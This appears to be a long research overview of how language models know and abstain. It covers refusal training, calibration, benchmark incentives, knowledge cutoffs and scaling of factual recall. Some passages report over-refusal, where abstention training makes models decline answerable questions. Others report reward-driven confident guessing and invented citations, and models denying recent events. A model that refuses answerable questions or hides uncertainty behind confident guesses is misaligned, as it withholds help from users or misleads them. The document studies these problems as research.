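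- Stated confidence. The tester asks the model how sure it is. Some research finds this better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained on human preferences, but models seldom express uncertainty of their own accord.
- Probes. The tester trains a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether an answer is right, as Gekhman and colleagues did to find hidden knowledge. This requires access to the model's internals.

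Entropy turns agreement into a number. If answer $j$ makes up a share $p_j$ of the samples, the uncertainty is:

$$u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

Ten identical answers give 0, a split of seven to three gives 0.61, and ten different answers give 2.30.

But agreement among samples does not guarantee that an answer is right or will stay the same after an update. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) had five versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. When an answer changed from right to wrong between versions, all 20 samples agreed in 63.8% of cases. Samples are more likely to agree when there are only two labels, so the share might be lower for factual questions. Still, an update can make a model consistently wrong about a fact, as happened to the models in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* that kept answering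 with the newest fact.

Ma and colleagues also found that one update to GPT-3.5 made its answers much less consistent, although its accuracy was similar. A developer who has the system abstain when agreement among its answers falls below a threshold may therefore have to choose a new threshold for each version.

### Training a model to abstain

A developer can also train a model to express uncertainty itself. In a widely used method, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, did this in four steps:

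1. Ask the model every question in a training set and compare its answers with the reference answers.
2. Put the questions it answers correctly in one group and the rest in another.
3. Write the reference answer after each question, followed by "I am sure" for the first group and "I am unsure" for the second. A variant replaces the answers in the second group with an expression of uncertainty.
4. Fine-tune the model on the result.

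After R-Tuning, a model gives an answer and indicates whether it is sure. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect. On factual questions from subject areas outside the training set, a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters scored 77.3 with R-Tuning and 64.1 with ordinary fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter version did slightly worse with R-Tuning than without it (74.6 against 78.1).

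Another version of R-Tuning sorts questions without reference answers. It samples ten answers to each question and treats the half of the questions whose answers have the highest entropy as uncertain. Instead of training the model to refuse, developers can leave out the unknown questions or use open-book tuning. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that open-book tuning supplies the missing information in the prompt, so that the model does not learn to invent it.

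Training a model to say "I don't know" can make it decline questions it could have answered. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, cite a test in which such training cut accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA from 45.05% to 28.57%. They attribute the drop to two conflicts in the training data: questions that look almost identical to the model can have opposite labels, and the labels can go out of date.

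### When the labels go out of date

Like SLiCK's labels, these describe only the weights that the developer tested, so each update would require new ones. If $\mu(q;\theta_0)$ is the share of correct answers to question $q$ under the original weights $\theta_0$, and $\tau$ is the threshold for knowing a fact, then the training target is:

$$y(q) = \begin{cases} \text{the answer} & \text{if } \mu(q;\theta_0) \geq \tau \\ \text{"I don't know"} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

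A later update can make these targets wrong. Take the invented town of Port Ellery again:

1. The original model cannot say who designed the lighthouse, but it can say who designed the town hall. The developer labels the lighthouse question "I don't know" and keeps the answer to the other.
2. Fine-tuning teaches the model to respond accordingly.
3. A later update teaches it who designed the lighthouse and damages its memory of the town hall.
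4. If the trained responses persist, the model declines the lighthouse question, which it could now answer, and confidently names the wrong architect for the town hall.

Whether the last step happens depends on what the model learned from the refusals. If it learned to decline particular questions or subjects, the refusals will go out of date. If it learned to decline whenever its internal signals indicate uncertainty, the refusals may adjust as its knowledge changes. Zhang and colleagues' results give the second possibility some support, because the ability to express uncertainty carried over to questions unlike those in training.

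There is very little direct evidence. The closest is an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered correctly and with high certainty. The probability the model gave to the right option then rose on 69% of the MMLU questions where it had been below 0.5. "I don't know" labels can therefore start to go out of date during the refusal training itself. But the 69% counts any rise, even one from 0.20 to 0.25, so the share of labels that became wrong must be smaller. Their method, CRaFT, does this fine-tuning first and drops "I don't know" examples for questions on which the model improved.

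R-Tuning's main version may even cause the problem, since it trains the model on the right answer to a question together with the words "I am unsure". If the model learns the answer, "I am unsure" is no longer true. Zhang and colleagues trained on the data only once, which probably limited the effect.

No published experiment seems to have trained a model to decline questions it can't answer, changed particular facts in a separate update, and then checked whether its refusals were still appropriate for those facts. In the nearest result, Pletenev and colleagues' model stopped declining altogether after learning ten new facts, so it had no outdated refusals. After narrow fine-tuning, confident answers about lost facts may therefore be a more common problem than outdated refusals.

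*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that the order of training also matters. Models kept their general ability and factual accuracy when they learned to decline unknown questions first and harmful requests second, but the reverse order substantially reduced both.

After unlearning, a model that no longer gives the original answer may invent another. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) therefore trains the model to refuse as a separate objective. Learned refusals can spread to related facts. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model that had learned to answer "No idea" on certain topics also gave refusal-style answers to 3.4% of questions on related material it was supposed to keep. The share ranged from 0.5% for space missions to 9.0% for subjects close to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes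 between Britain and Iceland.

### How post-training changes confidence and refusals

GPT-4 provided an early sign that post-training affects calibration. OpenAI's 2023 report on the model showed that its probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but no longer did after reinforcement learning. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had already found that large pretrained models can be well calibrated on such questions. Neither result shows how often a chatbot says "I don't know" when it should.

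In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured refusals directly. They trained four open models on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a refusal. In a second set of runs, they replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, such as ones that lacked essential information, and rewarded the model for replying "I don't know" to those.

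The ordinary training reduced refusals by more than 80% in some cases. The table shows results after each kind of training.

| Model | Unanswerable factual questions refused, ordinary | With 10% unanswerable | AMC 2023 problems solved, ordinary | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 94% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 9% | 99% | 57% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 16% | 35% | 57% | 47% |
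| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1% | 70% | 15% | 12% |

Accuracy fell most on AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems. On the four other mathematics tests, it never fell by more than 5 points.

No one can answer the factual questions in this test, such as where all aliens are located. *I-CALM* (2026) notes that such questions are common in research on abstention. But recognizing that a question is impossible is different from noticing that you don't know an ordinary fact. The benchmarks also included no answerable factual questions, so a model that had learned to decline everything except mathematics would have scored just as well. The 99% is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge.

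Refusals learned this way may also depend on the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed this instruction from the test prompts, the model's accuracy on these questions dropped to zero.

A model that stops declining may still have the internal signal that it should. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, argue that fine-tuning damages the expression of self-knowledge and leaves the self-knowledge itself intact. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, after which it declined far fewer unanswerable ones. They offer two kinds of evidence:

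- Only 60 steps of training on refusals brought back much of the lost behaviour.
- A probe trained on the original model's internal states could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions when they applied it to the fine-tuned model.

They then returned selected weights to their original values and adjusted them to work with the rest. On questions about invented concepts, the model's F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions it declined with the share of its refusals that were justified, rose from 35.5% to 71.9%. Its accuracy on HotpotQA hardly changed, going from 30.65% to 30.30%.

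Both kinds of evidence have limits. Sixty training steps may be enough to teach a new habit without restoring an old ability. The probe worked on FalseQA, whose unanswerable questions *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes as resting on false premises. A model can detect that such a question is odd regardless of which facts it has lost. A better test would check whether the probe classifies facts the model lost during fine-tuning as unknown. Without such a test, the probe result supports only the claim that fine-tuned models can still detect faulty questions.

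### Why guessing pays

The usual way of scoring models gives developers little reason to preserve abstention. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that is right with probability $p$ averages $p$ points per question by guessing and none by abstaining, so it should always guess. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to training on human preferences, since people often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

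*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but only because it answered almost every question, and it got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more often and made far fewer errors.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the prompt. With a penalty of $t/(1-t)$, guessing is worthwhile if:

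$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t$$

A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

To test the effect, Kalai and colleagues added a simple safeguard to four models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed.

| Model | Accuracy without safeguard | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with stated penalty of 1, without safeguard | Score with stated penalty of 1, with safeguard |
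|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer would reject the safeguard based on accuracy alone but adopt it after counting the penalty for wrong answers. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. This shows that the models were strongly overconfident even when the prompt stated the penalty.

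The safeguard also raised scores when the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without mentioning it, so applying the penalty seems to matter more for this comparison than stating it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that an unstated scoring rule is closer to ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering.

It is harder to tell whether incentives cause the guessing. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) objects that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and incentives as causes but do not separate them experimentally. Naboulsi gave 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 open models from different stages of training. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations also raised the rate by 47.8 points more in post-trained models than in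 pretrained ones.

But Naboulsi expected that if rewards had caused the rise, it would be greatest where the incentive to invent a source was strongest, and it was not. The test had only a 73% chance of detecting the predicted effect. Adding three models raised that chance to 83%, and the effect still did not appear. Naboulsi concludes that incentives are a possible but unproven cause, since the models may have just been following the instruction to provide citations. Proof would require changing the reward during training.

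When Shi, Zhao and Song rewarded refusals on a tenth of the training problems, Qwen2.5 7B declined 81% of unanswerable word problems, compared with 1% after ordinary training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a moderate reward for "I don't know" also reduces wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Rewards can suppress or restore abstention, at least on the kinds of question used in training. Neither study shows how much of the guessing in commercial models comes from their developers' pursuit of benchmark scores.

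## Where a model's knowledge stops in time

A model cannot have learned about an event that happened after its developer stopped collecting training data. Many developers therefore publish a knowledge cutoff, the date at which the data ends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation gives a cutoff of April 30, 2026 for the model, which came out in September 2026. In practice, a model's knowledge tends to thin out over months rather than stop at a single date, and it may end years earlier for one source than for another.

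Three dates can differ for the same model:

- the stated cutoff, which the developer gives for the end of the training data;
- the effective cutoff, up to which the model in fact answers well;
- the self-reported cutoff, which the model gives when a user asks.

### Why there is no single date

Training data comes from many sources, which the developer collects at different times. The European Union's AI Act provides some evidence of this. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template includes a field for the latest date of collection.

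OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates the company's web crawl from about March 2013 to May 2026 and gives August 6, 2026 as the latest collection date for any of the data, more than three months after the stated cutoff. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions data from as late as July 2026, although the stated cutoff is May. The late data may be mostly code, practice tasks or ratings of the model's answers, with little news, so these summaries don't show that either model knows what happened in July.

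Even a web crawl that runs up to the cutoff contains relatively little text about the last few months. If a developer collects text at the end of June, people have had only a few weeks to write about an election held in early June. An election held two years earlier has also appeared in encyclopedia articles, later news stories and academic papers. Since a model usually needs many exposures to learn a fact, it may learn the older result well but barely learn the newer one.

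Post-training can extend a model's knowledge slightly past its stated cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the cutoff may cover only the pretraining data, while user preference data that the developer collects later can reveal a little about subsequent events.

Recently collected training data can also contain old information. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to write some of GPT-6 Astra's training text, and unless those models were given newer documents, they could only repeat facts from before their own cutoffs.

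### Finding the date from old versions of a page

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff" and defined it separately for each source. In their sense, a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the date of the version of Wikipedia that best matches the model's predictions. They find it using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens:

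$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here $P_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to token $x_i$ given the tokens before it. Suppose a ten-token sentence names a football club's manager in one token, and the model assigns each of the other nine tokens a probability of 0.5. If it assigns 0.6 to the former manager's name and 0.05 to the current manager's, the perplexity is 1.96 for the old version of the sentence and 2.52 for the new one. The lower perplexity indicates that the old version is closer to what the model learned.

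The researchers applied this to Wikipedia as follows:

1. They took about 5,000 of the most frequently edited articles and downloaded a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. They measured the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. They averaged the results for each month after discarding the highest and lowest 2.5%, then rescaled the averages so that the lowest month was 0 and the highest was 1.
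4. They took the month with the lowest value as the effective cutoff.

The method worked well on three models trained on the Pile, a public collection that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020. Perplexity was lowest for exactly that month. Other models matched much older versions than their training data would suggest:

| Model | Newest relevant training data | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia |
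|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J | Wikipedia copy from March 2020 | March 2020 |
| FalconRW | Web pages up to February 2023, without Wikipedia's own site | Around January 2020 |
| RedPajama | Wikipedia copy from March 2023 | Mid-2019 |

To explain the gap, Cheng and colleagues searched the models' training data for copies of the same articles. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data came from versions older than 2023. Much of it came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers use. A new release of the archive includes many pages that nobody has updated in years, so a 2023 crawl can contain Wikipedia text from 2016.

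Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters miss many. Two copies of an article may differ only in spacing or citation numbers, and the filter then treats them as different texts. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site, but copies on other sites got through. Old versions therefore appear many times, while the official recent copy usually appears once.

A comparison of two Pythia models supports this explanation. The Pile intentionally includes three copies of its Wikipedia text. In a version of Pythia trained without those repeats, the sharp minimum at March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. Removing duplicates can therefore make a model's knowledge older if it removes the intended copies of a recent source but leaves accidental copies of old ones. Developers also usually shuffle their training text instead of ordering it by date, so newer versions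 do not come last.

The minimum fell at the same date in Pythia and LLaMA models of very different sizes, though the curves for small models were less smooth.

A model with an early effective cutoff can still know later facts. RedPajama's training data included the 2023 copy of Wikipedia, so the model might well answer some questions about 2022. It is more likely to mix old and new facts than to lack the new ones entirely, giving a city's old population or a company's former head because those appeared more often in its training data. The earlier finding that models can still accept a fact after training has replaced it points to the same risk. The method requires access to token probabilities, which rules out many commercial models.

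### Finding the date from news questions

A tester who can see only a model's answers can ask about dated events instead. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) does this with questions drawn from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025. DeepSeek-V3 turned the items into about 8,400 candidate questions, and the researchers selected 1,713 by hand. They rejected questions a model could answer without having seen the news, such as when Cinco de Mayo was in 2021. One question they kept asks who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024.

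The prompt tells the model to write "I don't know" if it does not know the answer. DeepSeek-V3 then compares each answer with the reference and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points. Its grades agreed closely with those of two human graders on a sample of 500 questions.

An algorithm called PELT puts the scores in order of the events' dates and looks for sudden changes in their average. It chooses the number of changes $m$ and their positions $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_m$ to minimise:

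$$\sum_{i=1}^{m+1} C\left(y_{\tau_{i-1}+1}, \dots, y_{\tau_i}\right) + \beta m$$

The scores are $y$, and $C$ measures how much they vary within a segment. A common choice for $C$ is the sum of squared differences from the segment's average. The penalty $\beta$ stops the algorithm from splitting the series at every small fluctuation. With scores of 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, a single segment has an average of 1, so $C$ is 6. Splitting it in the middle makes $C$ 0 for both halves but adds $\beta$, so the algorithm reports a change if $\beta$ is below 6.

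The table compares the results with the dates developers declared and the dates the models gave for themselves. The declared dates come from Pęzik and colleagues.

| Model | Declared cutoff | Detected drops | Self-reported cutoff | Declined after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | Late 2023 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | April 2024 | 95% |
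| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | April 2023, August 2023 | 2021 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 | 32% |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | January 2023, March 2024 | August 2024 | 83% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | November 2023 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | January 2024 | November 2023 | 13% |

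Other sources confirm some of the declared dates. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* also gives August 2023 for Claude 3 Opus, and Paleka and colleagues found that OpenAI's documentation gives October 2023 for GPT-4o.

For Grok-4, GPT-4o and the two Claude models, the last large drop came close to the declared date. GPT-OSS-120B's only drop came ten months before its declared date. It declined to answer only 32% of the later questions and averaged 0.19 out of 2 on them, so most of the answers it gave must have been wrong. Gemma 3 4B declined even less often. A user of either model would get little warning that a question is beyond the model's knowledge.

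The cutoff dates that models gave for themselves were often wrong by more than a year. People mostly write about a model after its release, so the model's training text contains little about it but a great deal about earlier chatbots. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, which is the declared cutoff of the much older GPT-3.5. It most likely picked up the date from text about GPT-3.5 or text that GPT-3.5 wrote.

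The earlier drops are harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have pretrained the model on data up to early 2023 and then added a smaller amount of later text. But at least eleven models from nine companies show a drop between February 19 and 26, 2023, and so many developers are unlikely to have ended their main data collection in the same week. The questions may have become harder then, or something about the public web may have changed. Grok-4 showed no such drop, so harder questions cannot be the whole explanation.

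The test also cannot fully distinguish missing knowledge from a habit of refusing to answer. If post-training has taught a model to refuse questions about events after its declared cutoff, its score will fall at that date even if its weights contain later facts. Pęzik and colleagues record refusals for this reason, but a refusal doesn't show what the model would have answered.

Lucky guesses and grading errors add some noise. For example, a model can guess the winner of a tennis match half the time if the question names both players. But only 20 of 252 answers that one model the researchers examined gave about events after its cutoff earned full marks, too few to hide the drop.

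### What developers state

The next table gives stated cutoffs for models available in late 2026.

| Model | Developer | Released | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | October 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | September 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | September 2026 | June 2026 |
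| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | April 30, 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | August 2026 | February 1, 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | February 2026 | January 2025 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | August 2024 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | September 2026 | None found |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | September 2026 | None found |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | August 2026 | None found |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | August 2026 | None found |
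| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral AI | April 2026 | None found |

The Claude cutoffs come from Anthropic's *Models overview*, and the GPT-6 Astra cutoff from OpenAI's documentation. "The Epoch Brief" (Epoch AI, November 2026) dates the release of Fable 5.2 to November 9. For the other six developers, the table relies on *How stale is your AI?* (Jozefiak, 2026), a private tracker that links to the developers' own pages. Jozefiak last checked it on September 16, 2026, and found a published cutoff for only 10 of 20 models. He cautions that a blank entry does not prove the developer never published a date.

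Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro about a year after the model's stated knowledge cutoff. For the Claude models in the table, the gap was three to five months. A newer model can therefore have an earlier cutoff than an older one, so the release date alone is a poor guide to how recent a model's knowledge is.

Developers also mean different things by "cutoff". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff" separately, although both are June 2026. Anthropic (2026) describes the May 2026 cutoff of Claude Opus 5 on its Transparency Hub as the date up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". This is closer to an effective cutoff, which explains how the company could give May as the cutoff while using some data from July. OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra gives only one date, labelled as the knowledge cutoff.

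The European filings can help where a developer states no cutoff. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives the French company Mistral AI a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires data, and quotes its policy of not communicating about its training datasets. Yet Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for Ministral 3 8B gives July 2025 as the latest collection date, about four months before the model's release. The summary also lists the model as dependent on Mistral Small 3.1, from March 2025, so some of Ministral's knowledge may come from the earlier model's training.

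Enforcement of the duty began on August 2, 2026, according to *GPAI Training Transparency* by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin. The lab found 80 summaries but none for 46 other models that it believes need one, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. A summary gives only the newest date in the data, which shows little about how much of the data is that recent.

### Denying recent events

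When a model lacks information about an event, it may claim that the event never happened. The boxer George Foreman died in March 2025. If asked for the date of his death, a model with older knowledge might reply that he is still alive. Pęzik and colleagues use this example to show how a grader can mistake a plausible but outdated answer for a correct one, and a user could make the same mistake.

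Old knowledge can also affect answers to questions that don't mention a date. In one test, Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. The answer relied on less protective American thresholds and did not mention that the European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024. Nothing in the answer indicated that its information might be out of date. Access to search doesn't necessarily solve this, because the model may not recognise that the question calls for recent information.

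Developers sometimes fill specific gaps in a model's knowledge through the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes a passage from Claude Opus 5's system prompt about export controls and a suspension that happened after its training data ended. In the passage, the model is told to confirm that the suspension happened and to look for newer information if it can search. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so without it the model would still lack the information.

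A model may also deny something it has learned. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added a system prompt stating that its knowledge cutoff was November 2023, one month later than the official date, the model correctly answered that the two had met in San Francisco on November 15.

Paleka and colleagues say they cannot confirm that GPT-4o was trained on later data. In October, the press was already discussing a November visit, so it might have guessed the date. But the prompt clearly changed the model's answers. GPT-4o's 99% refusal rate after October 2023 in LLMLagBench may therefore partly reflect what post-training taught it about its cutoff.

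### Leaked answers in forecasting tests

An inaccurate cutoff can also invalidate a test of whether models can predict events. The most reliable test is to ask about the future and wait, but that can take months or years, so researchers often prefer backtesting, in which they ask about past events that came after the model's stated cutoff. If the training data contains some of the outcomes, the test partly measures recall.

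Suppose a model correctly predicts 60% of yes-or-no questions when it doesn't already know the answers, and its training data has given it the answers to a tenth of the questions in a test. It will score $0.9 \times 60\% + 10\% = 64\%$. With the same leaked answers, a model with no forecasting ability would score 55% instead of 50%. These gains are small, but many differences between forecasting systems are also small.

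Developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers become less reliable. A published cutoff doesn't guarantee that the model has seen nothing later, which a backtest requires. A researcher who trusted GPT-6 Astra's stated cutoff might test it on questions about events from May to August 2026. But OpenAI's filing allows for training data from as late as August 6, so the model could have learned some of the answers in training.

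Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release. The release date is safer because developers rarely change the weights of a released version. As cutoffs get closer to release dates, the two approaches become almost the same. Even then, an updated system prompt can reveal later events. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the system prompt for Claude's chat service mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

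Even when the cutoff is right, a forecasting system that can search the web may still find later information, because limiting results to earlier dates doesn't always keep it out. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to the months before the announcement. One page in the results was dated January but mentioned the prize.

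The choice of questions can also give away answers. Suppose a tester in 2025 reuses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model can deduce "no" from the fact that the tester already has the answer, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, had a similar flaw.

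## How knowledge differs between models and between releases

Two models with the same cutoff can differ widely in what they know. A larger model usually knows more than a smaller one. A newer version may know less than the one it replaces, or it may know as much but decline to answer. Even a version that scores higher overall usually gets some questions wrong that the old version got right.

### How knowledge grows with size

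Li's benchmark, Incompressible Knowledge Probes, measures how far a model's knowledge extends from famous facts to obscure ones. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. Li built it as follows:

1. GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions. About 82% of the questions it proposed were easy, however hard the prompt told it to make them, because a model cannot reliably write questions about facts it doesn't know.
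2. For harder questions, Li took 557 facts from Wikidata and 345 computer scientists from bibliographic databases. The model has to name each scientist's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Another 97 questions were mostly handwritten.
3. Six models of increasing size, from one with half a billion parameters up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorted the questions into tiers. Tier 3, for example, contains questions that the third model answered correctly and the second did not. None of the six could answer the questions in tier 7.
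4. Li discarded about 15% of the candidates because a smaller model had answered them and a larger one had not, which often means that a question is ambiguous. A later check removed 89 more from the scoring.

The table gives an example from each tier and the share of the tier that four models answered correctly.

| Tier | Example | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
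| 1 | The capital of Norway | 97% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| 2 | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 96% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| 3 | The year Hunan Normal University opened | 51% | 84% | 96% | 99% |
| 4 | The first year of the journal *Cancer* | 26% | 71% | 89% | 96% |
| 5 | The founding year of Eliot, Maine | 3% | 30% | 64% | 95% |
| 6 | The founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 1% | 10% | 23% | 67% |
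| 7 | The country where Tadekho Hill is | 1% | 6% | 10% | 20% |

Scores in tier 7 are hard to interpret. SmolLM2-360M, which has only 362 million parameters, scored 18% there, nearly as much as GPT-5.5. Li acknowledges that some correct answers in this tier are lucky guesses.

A model's overall score $A$ is the average of its seven tier scores. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, it follows a simple formula, where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions:

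$$A \approx 0.242 + 0.159\,\log_{10} N$$

The formula gives 37.6% for a model with 7 billion parameters, 53.5% for 70 billion and 69.4% for 700 billion. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 points. The formula explains 91% of the variation in scores ($R^2 = 0.91$).

The way Li selected the questions contributes to this close fit, because step 4 removes many of the questions on which a smaller model beats a larger one. But model size also explained 90% of the variation on SimpleQA, whose questions were not selected this way, although only ten models had published scores.

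Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. For these models, the total number of parameters predicts the score better ($R^2 = 0.67$) than the number active for each token ($R^2 = 0.41$). Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, for example, has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active, and it scored 64.7%. The formula gives 65.5% using the total and 43.8% using the active number, so a model's facts seem to be spread across all its weights.

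Benjamin and Lawrence (2026) reanalysed the first version of this study in *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found the contrast between active and total parameter counts smaller than it looks. Most of the mixture models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and this narrow range lowers $R^2$. When they tested how well each count predicts the size of a model left out of the fit, the typical error was 1.69-fold with active parameters and 1.49-fold with total parameters.

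### Better reasoning without more facts

Small models keep getting better at reasoning. Other researchers have proposed a "densing law", under which the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability halves about every 3.5 months. If this applied to obscure facts, models of the same size would gain 1.29 points a month on Li's benchmark. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was 0.13 points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33), which is not distinguishable from zero.

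Li also calculated the trend for scores that developers had published on other benchmarks. The last row uses the 93 models from the formula above.

| Benchmark | Number of open models | Variation explained by size | Monthly gain at the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 52% | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 25 | 69% | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | 0.58 points |
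| SimpleQA | 10 | 90% | 0.03 points |
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | 93 | 91% | 0.09 points |

Among models of the same size, scores have risen faster on benchmarks that depend more on reasoning. This fits Li's argument that better training can pack skills, but not isolated facts, into fewer weights. A model that has learned long division can divide any two numbers, but it has to learn each museum's opening date separately.

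Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the analysis while allowing for differences between developers and between model families, and the trend stayed flat. They add that this result doesn't refute the densing law in general, because nobody intended the law to cover factual recall.

The flat trend also doesn't show that small models have no room for more facts. Lin and colleagues' small WikiExpert model learned many more facts once its training text restated them, so the trend may just reflect training texts that still seldom repeat obscure facts. Slow progress is also possible. The top of the interval is a gain of 0.33 points a month, which over a year would have the same effect as making a model 1.8 times as large.

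How often people write about a subject strongly affects whether models know it. For 78 of the Wikidata questions, Li found a correlation of 0.77 between the subject's page views on English Wikipedia and the share of models that answered correctly. But models don't know all the facts about a famous subject equally well. For subjects with articles in at least 16 languages, models gave the right name 73% of the time and the right founding year only 47% of the time. People who mention a famous bridge, for example, rarely say when it opened. Two models of the same size may therefore know different obscure facts if their training texts cover different details.

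### Knowledge hidden by refusals

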